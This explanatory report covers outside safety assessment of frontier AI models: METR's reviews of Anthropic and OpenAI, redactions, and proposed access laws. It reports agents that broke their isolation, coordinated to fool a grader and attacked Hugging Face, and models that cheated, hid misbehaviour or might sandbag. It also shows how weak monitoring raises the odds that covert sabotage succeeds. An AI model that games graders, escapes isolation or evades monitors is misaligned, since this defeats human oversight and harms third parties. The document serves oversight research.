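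These figures leave a lot of room for judgement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

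METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't check whether they would have weighed the evidence differently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment settled on a figure of about two, so even people who had seen the evidence may not all have agreed.

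Access to private documents still revealed something that outsiders couldn't have found. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said that it fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it didn't show how close to a doubling Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

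A committee of the British House of Commons later asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White repeated that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it wasn't hiding a disagreement. But Commons committees can take evidence in private, and the risk of informing rivals is a weaker reason to refuse a private reading than to redact a public report.

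### Six days with the records of an attack

The Hugging Face investigation concerned behavior closer to planning. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. They set up joint projects to fool the program they thought would grade them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked. One agent coordinated others by sending them hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

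This is unusually direct evidence that agents can divide up a long task and work on it for days, and an outsider with an ordinary account could not have seen any of it. OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt was working for METR under contract.

On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. They asked:

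- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did and in what order;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they tried to conceal it;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem.

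Within those limits, the investigators could reconstruct a plan that the agents had carried out, but they couldn't find out how reliably the agents would do it again. To do that, they needed to run the main model in similar situations. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of this model, a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the most useful experiment.

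METR had already set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For deeper work, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. In the OpenAI investigation, METR got most of the transcripts and spoke with staff, but it couldn't run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

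The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, for which it selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. In its draft reports, METR noted gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Because of this test, readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that the records were nearly complete.

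Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. With longer visits, they could have checked more of Sol's work by hand, although nobody could have read everything.

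OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the public could see. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the raw chain of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM, which would have helped readers judge whether the agents' persistence came from something particular to that model or is likely to appear in others.

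METR again described its own incentives. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and they say this affected drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR also did not get to read OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication and didn't check its claims, so the fact that METR investigated is no reason to trust that report more.

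### What METR undertakes to do

The terms METR published on 14 October 2026 go further than those of the Frontier Risk Report. A company can still redact non-public information, but METR has the right to disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms cover METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the acceleration assessment.

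This right is modest but useful. It lets readers of the November assessment know that most of METR's reasons for its confident-looking estimate are unpublished, so they can give the estimate less weight than one that other researchers could reproduce. They might otherwise have assumed that the published evidence was all there was.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also proposes that the organisation analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. METR would also examine how much automation is speeding up progress, and whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. Any assessment of that last question has to cover planning.

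METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but companies give it access and free tokens. OpenAI supplied an estimated $400,000 worth of tokens for the Hugging Face investigation. METR probably depends more on the access than on the tokens. It lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 and describes 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three are about models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models' weights. Every listed report on a leading closed model therefore depended on a company's cooperation.

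METR has said it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight or accountability. Companies have described its role more ambitiously. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that teams such as METR check whether companies keep their safety commitments, and compared these teams to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

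SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

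The objection about authority is the strongest of these. Closeness to a company doesn't necessarily bias an assessor, and METR published several findings that the companies it assessed can't have welcomed. But METR can't compel anyone to answer a question, and its account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that the need to be invited back affected what it wrote. Its reports are best read as the work of well-informed assessors who depend on the companies' cooperation.

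### The negotiations over publication rights

In his September essay, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the discussions.

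Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the talks included editorial restrictions until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Reuters's sources were anonymous, but the November assessment fits their account fairly well. Anthropic kept to the literal wording of Amodei's pledge by letting METR publish its main findings, but it removed most of the evidence behind them.

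The companies mainly worry that evaluators who work inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that one proposed safeguard would have employees watch the evaluators work. Another would bar people embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

Both measures have drawbacks. Employees who watch an evaluator at work could see the test questions, and other staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Banning evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to compare the companies' models under the same conditions. METR could assign different people to each company, but there are few qualified evaluators.

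Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

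METR already restricts what its own staff can know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number of colleagues who could spot a mistake in an assessment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters story, argues for sharing information in confidence because some facts could help malicious actors and others, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. It also named SecureBio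 and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company.

The argument about rivals is only partly commercial. Anthropic has called for AI development to slow down, and publishing whatever makes its research faster could speed it up instead. But assessors often need the same facts to judge risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

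Readers lose little when a developer shares evidence with an assessor in confidence, if the question is narrow and has a definite answer. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used confidential details of the models' architecture to rule out long unwritten reasoning. Readers have to trust that METR read these details correctly, but they can use the answer without seeing them. Readers lose more when METR judges that AI caused perhaps 80% of a company's acceleration, because that judgement combines many uncertain pieces of evidence and no one outside can see how METR weighed them.

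In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, thinks most questions about loss of control are still of this harder kind. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a company's training may simply have taught its models to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers can't develop good standards from opaque judgements, and they need to see one another's evidence to find out which methods work.

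## Whether the evidence supports judgements of safety

Companies can't wait for settled methods before deciding whether a model is safe to use, so they argue from the evidence they have. Anthropic has concluded in a series of risk reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026 all agreed that the risk was low, but they became more critical of the evidence. The usual argument depends on what a model can't do:

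1. A particular harm requires certain abilities.
2. A model with those abilities would show them in tests.
3. The model didn't show them.
4. The model in use is no more capable than the one in the tests.
5. The risk of that harm is therefore low.

Planning matters to judgements of safety because many of the worst harms take a long series of dependent steps. In its 2025 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic claimed strong reassurance about harms that would require "extended, high-reliability execution" and evasion of detection, but weaker reassurance about other harms. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examined similar abilities, including secret keeping and "careful and decisive action".

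| Step in the argument | Where planning matters | Missing information that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires certain abilities | A covert attack may take many dependent steps | Agents' permissions and gaps in monitoring, which determine how many steps an attack takes |
| A model with those abilities would show them in tests | Scores on long tasks depend on tools, budget and effort | The harness, the token budget and the raw reasoning, which might reveal deliberate underperformance |
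| The model didn't show them | A few long tasks may decide the result | The number of attempts, discarded runs and unpublished results |
| The model in use is no more capable than the one in the tests | Time horizons can double within months | Newer internal versions and better harnesses |

Undisclosed training data matters less for this argument than for claims that a model plans well. Test problems in the training data usually raise a model's scores, so a model that still fails is probably weak at planning.

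Even a perfect test of planning wouldn't measure how many steps a model needs to cause harm, since that depends on the company's safeguards. Suppose a model completes each step of a sabotage attempt with probability 0.95 and errors are independent. It would complete a 50-step plan about 8% of the time. If it already had permission to change the monitoring settings and needed only five steps, it would succeed about 77% of the time.

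An unreliable planner is also more dangerous when its failures go unnoticed. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $c$ the chance that it fails and somebody catches it. A model that keeps trying until one of these happens will eventually succeed with probability

$$\frac{s}{s+c}.$$

With $s = 0.08$, that is 8% if monitors catch every failure, but about 47% if they catch only one failure in ten. An argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm therefore also needs evidence about monitoring.

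### What METR could conclude about GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, because cheating had ruined its own measurement.

Bayes' rule helps to show how much each piece of evidence contributes. If $D$ means that Sol was far ahead of the trend and $E$ is the evidence, then

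$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose that one new model in 50 is far ahead of the trend, which is odds of 1 to 49. If a test would have failed in the same way whatever the model's ability, its failure doesn't change those odds. If a model far ahead of the trend would get benchmark scores as ordinary as Sol's only one time in five, while other models would always get them, then seeing such scores lowers the odds to 1 to 245, or about 0.4%. But if a company had handed over only its most ordinary-looking scores, a model far ahead of the trend would be almost as likely to produce them as any other model, and the probability would stay near 2%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but METR no longer had a sound measurement of its own to compare with OpenAI's scores.

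METR's conclusion was probably right. Fully automating AI research is a very demanding standard, and fairly rough evidence can show that a model falls well short of it. In November, OpenAI rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, which is still one level below Critical.

The conclusion supports little beyond that. A model that can't fully automate AI research might still speed it up a great deal, or do serious harm in some other way. Copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July, weeks after METR's evaluation.

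METR focused on ability because it considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It knew that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems, since this suggested OpenAI would probably detect worse ones too, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This reasoning is sound as long as models misbehave openly, but OpenAI can report only what it notices. METR accepts that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them.

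OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's account. Both sides informally understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It could have blocked a more alarming interpretation of the scores it had shared if those scores weren't public. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

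### Agreement with Anthropic, doubts about its evidence

METR's three reviews covered different risks and drew on different amounts of evidence.

| | October 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Misalignment of Anthropic's models as of July 2026 |
| What METR used | Unredacted drafts and further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation | Non-public documents, correspondence and METR's own tests | Anthropic's internal report |
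| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low | Low, as a best guess |
| METR's view of the company's evidence | Clear and reasonably complete, with some possible overconfidence | Inadequate to establish the conclusion | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the most favourable. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Its main doubts were about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the claim didn't specify which tasks, and thought it didn't cover simple reasoning about a harmful goal or about being in a test. Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident about the model's tendencies and its own monitoring.

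Anthropic answered METR's questions with more evidence, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR could accept some uncertainty about Opus 4's intentions because the model's abilities were limited, but this justification weakens as models become more capable.

### The survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, and reported that none believed the model met the threshold. It took this as evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, which it treated as an early proxy for research in other fields.

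METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to nearly every part of this. The lowest answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

Whether 45% is reassuring depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that missing a real danger costs $L$ and a false alarm costs $C$. A company should act as if the danger is real whenever its probability is higher than

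$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

A 50% cut-off makes sense only if missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad. If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad, the cut-off should be 1%. METR recommended adding an answer option for a chance below 1%, or letting employees give any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a safety level in Anthropic's policy, and the survey was described in its opening line as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed these as minor problems, along with the small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 respondents at random and all of them had said no, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

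Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them. According to Anthropic, they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but still worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

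One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one for each version of that report.

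Better wording wouldn't fix every problem. METR, which had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubted that people could judge such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical that employees who had barely used a model could tell how much better it would do with improved tools.

METR also questioned what Anthropic inferred from the survey. The company hadn't argued explicitly that AI research would become dangerous to automate before, say, biology or cybersecurity. Nor does AI have to automate research fully to speed it up dramatically. It could run and analyse every experiment while people chose the overall direction. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

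$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}.$$

With $f = 0.8$ and $k = 10$, research would go about 3.6 times as fast, even though people still did a fifth of the original work. Waiting for long training runs would reduce this gain. A survey about replacing a whole researcher could miss the speedup entirely.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shared data on internal use and examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but weren't enough. METR also relied substantially on its own tests and on months of use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had already written that it expected such assessments to "become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

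### Ruling out misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August set out a more detailed argument about misalignment in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later ones are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment. If a model did have hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

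In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would produce a reassuring result even when the risk was higher, the result is weak evidence that the models are safe.

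The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and used only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

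The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models' limited abilities, and those limits are becoming harder to demonstrate. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Mowshowitz's commentary on thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights that Anthropic also disclosed that the models' written reasoning had come under grading pressure "quite a lot". Such pressure makes clean reasoning less reassuring, as Google's accidental penalty on shortcuts showed.

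METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be reached before the risk becomes high. In February, Anthropic had said that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident that its models couldn't automate research, and a company that doesn't notice it has crossed a threshold may put off that work.

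### Models in use before outsiders see them

METR could rely partly on months of public use when it judged Opus 4.6, but no such record exists for a model that only employees can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a more powerful internal model in August and no plans to release it. The company was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Employees might notice worrying behaviour that the tests miss, but the public depends on the company to report it.

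Internal use can also be more dangerous. An agent that works on AI research may be able to change training code or read sensitive files, which an ordinary customer's agent can't do. In its August report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. According to the commentary on thezvi, the report also discloses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. In such a setting, a harmful plan might need far fewer steps than in a tightly restricted test.

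Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before giving them to staff, and OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests first. But outsiders usually learn about a model when it is released. For its November assessment, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to a model. Brinsa notes that this allows a comparison between released models and those never released. METR neither requested nor received permission to run the unreleased models, so it could study records of their performance but couldn't test whether a better harness would bring out more planning ability.

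Reviews also take time. METR's November review covered models dated 15 July and appeared 113 days later. Press reports of METR's later results indicate that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have roughly doubled before the review appeared. Similarly, by the time METR finished its review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had published a separate assessment of Mythos Preview, which the review explicitly didn't cover.

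Outside tests of internal models are possible. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) drew on eight open-ended challenges, from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered "noteworthy absences of evidence", meaning the lack of reports of things that people would probably have reported if the agents could do them. These absences are much weaker evidence inside a company, where few people can see what happened and confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking about it.

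### Mistakes in both directions

Secrecy can make a model look safer than it is. Readers of Anthropic's public August report, for instance, couldn't see the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

It can also leave exaggerated signs of danger uncorrected. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees said the company's strongest internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but anyone who saw only the first could greatly overestimate how quickly AI was advancing. If METR's estimate is too high, Anthropic's redactions make that harder for sceptics to show.

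Sometimes a company should act on a danger it can't confirm. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack abilities, according to Axios. The model turned out to meet the threshold for critical abilities. But failing to rule out an ability is not evidence that a model has it, and an unnecessary delay also has drawbacks.

The survey of 16 employees could have made the risk look higher or lower than it was. The five initial answers above the lowest category may have been a real warning or the result of a confusing question. Anthropic was right to investigate them, but it should have checked the reassuring answers just as carefully, since those employees could have misunderstood the question too. It could also have published the questions and how many people gave each answer, before and after the follow-up, without revealing how it trains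 its models.

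## Whether access should remain voluntary

Anthropic decided how much of its employee survey to publish, and no law required it to show METR the rest. Outsiders have seen most of the private evidence about planning only because a company agreed to show it. In 2026, governments, legislators and the companies proposed ways to make access more dependable, from a voluntary pledge to a federal law with daily fines.

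### Companies that choose their own assessors

When a developer lets an assessor see non-public information, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. According to Brundage and colleagues, this arrangement gives developers a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. For example, OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of the Hugging Face investigation in advance, and any company in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have withdrawn in secret.

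A company can also look for a lenient assessor. Suppose that each assessor has a probability $m$ of missing a serious problem, independently of the others, and that a company can try $k$ of them and publish only the best report. The chance that it gets at least one clean report is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of missing a problem, hiring three assessors instead of one raises the chance that at least one misses it from 20% to about 49%. Real assessors would often miss the same problems, so the increase would be smaller. But an assessor that hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient the first time. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

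### Objections to compulsion

Outside access takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people who know how to set up secure access, and they may be busy. They think standard procedures and a dedicated contact would help. Leaks are a more serious problem because nobody can undo them, and under a legal duty to grant access, people the company might not have chosen would see its secrets.

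Standards could also be set too early. If legislators had written METR's time horizon into law in January 2026, they would have required a test that couldn't reliably measure the best models by May. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, warn that auditing could turn into box-ticking or fall behind the industry. These risks are a good reason to keep any particular planning test out of the law, but a much weaker reason not to require access, since an assessor with access can change the tests as models improve.

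Requiring access by law might make companies less open. Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" without a legal duty, and a company facing penalties might have its lawyers work out the minimum it must provide. But lawyers also limit voluntary promises. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. A cautious company that took this advice would probably promise less.

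### What the European Union can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model to investigate Europe-wide risks, or to judge whether a company has complied when the company's documents aren't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

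These powers are broad enough to help with nearly every problem in testing long tasks. The Commission could ask for raw reasoning or the developer's harness, although the article names neither. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only by its own staff.

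The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. The Code covers planning more directly than most rules do, because it lists long-horizon planning among the abilities companies should consider when identifying serious risks. Under the Code, companies should also test a model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use, which guards against weak harnesses.

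Signatories to the Code must have independent outside evaluators test their models and must give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify what each involves. They proposed their three access levels to fill this gap. The Code is more specific about monitoring after release, where it includes access to the chain of thought and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

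A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process.
- The company has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

The exception for similar models could matter a lot for planning. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 largely by comparing it with Fable 5, and a company that did this for several releases in a row could go a long time without an outside test while small gains in reliability added up. Companies could also plausibly use the exception for failed searches for an evaluator, since few evaluators are qualified.

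Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What California requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

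The law doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators or give them anything. A company could publish a compliant report without revealing the harness, the number of attempts or any of the model's reasoning. Companies can redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions. They also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

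SB 53 also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

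The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, and it fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the closest fit among the incidents that must be reported, since the agents tried to fool a program they thought would grade them. But the law's definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the attack grew out of a hacking test. A hacking test arguably isn't designed to elicit deception, but Goyal and colleagues say the attack didn't trigger the duty to report.

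The definition therefore depends mostly on how much harm a model did, but a plan can reveal a lot about a model before anyone is hurt. For judging planning ability, how the agents communicated and divided the work matters more than the amount of damage.

### The White House accord and the secret federal review

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US government has preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach on 29 September. That day, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. “Super intelligence” is the administration's name for AI.

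*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

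Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to each hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No date is set for the auditors to finish.

The four layers and the deadlines do not specify what an auditor may see or whether anyone will publish the result. An auditor assigned to assess the controls could confirm that a company runs its planned tests without checking whether they still measure planning. An auditor at Anthropic early in the year might have found that the survey of 16 employees had gone ahead as planned, but missed the flaws METR found in its questions.

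Federal evaluators have separate access to unreleased models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order followed on 2 June. In August, the government and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept the framework private.

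This arrangement could produce the best evidence on planning, because the evaluators see models before release and don't depend on the companies for their income, but in practice outsiders can learn nothing from it. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, complained that nobody knows who the evaluators are or whether they are competent, so the public has to trust the White House and the companies. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework.

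### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The strongest American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three members from each party introduced on 23 July. The bill would apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place heavier duties on bigger developers.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
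| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own framework, so it would reveal little about planning unless the framework covered it. The verifier would go further and judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It could request unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The bill explicitly covers internal use, so it would apply to unreleased models.

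The access rules don't name raw reasoning among the materials they cover. A verifier could make a strong case that it is reasonably necessary for detecting deliberate underperformance, but the company could dispute this. Naming it explicitly would avoid the argument. Companies could also restrict yearly auditors' note-taking and copying. This is a sensible defence against leaks, but it would make it very hard to follow a plan through a million-token transcript.

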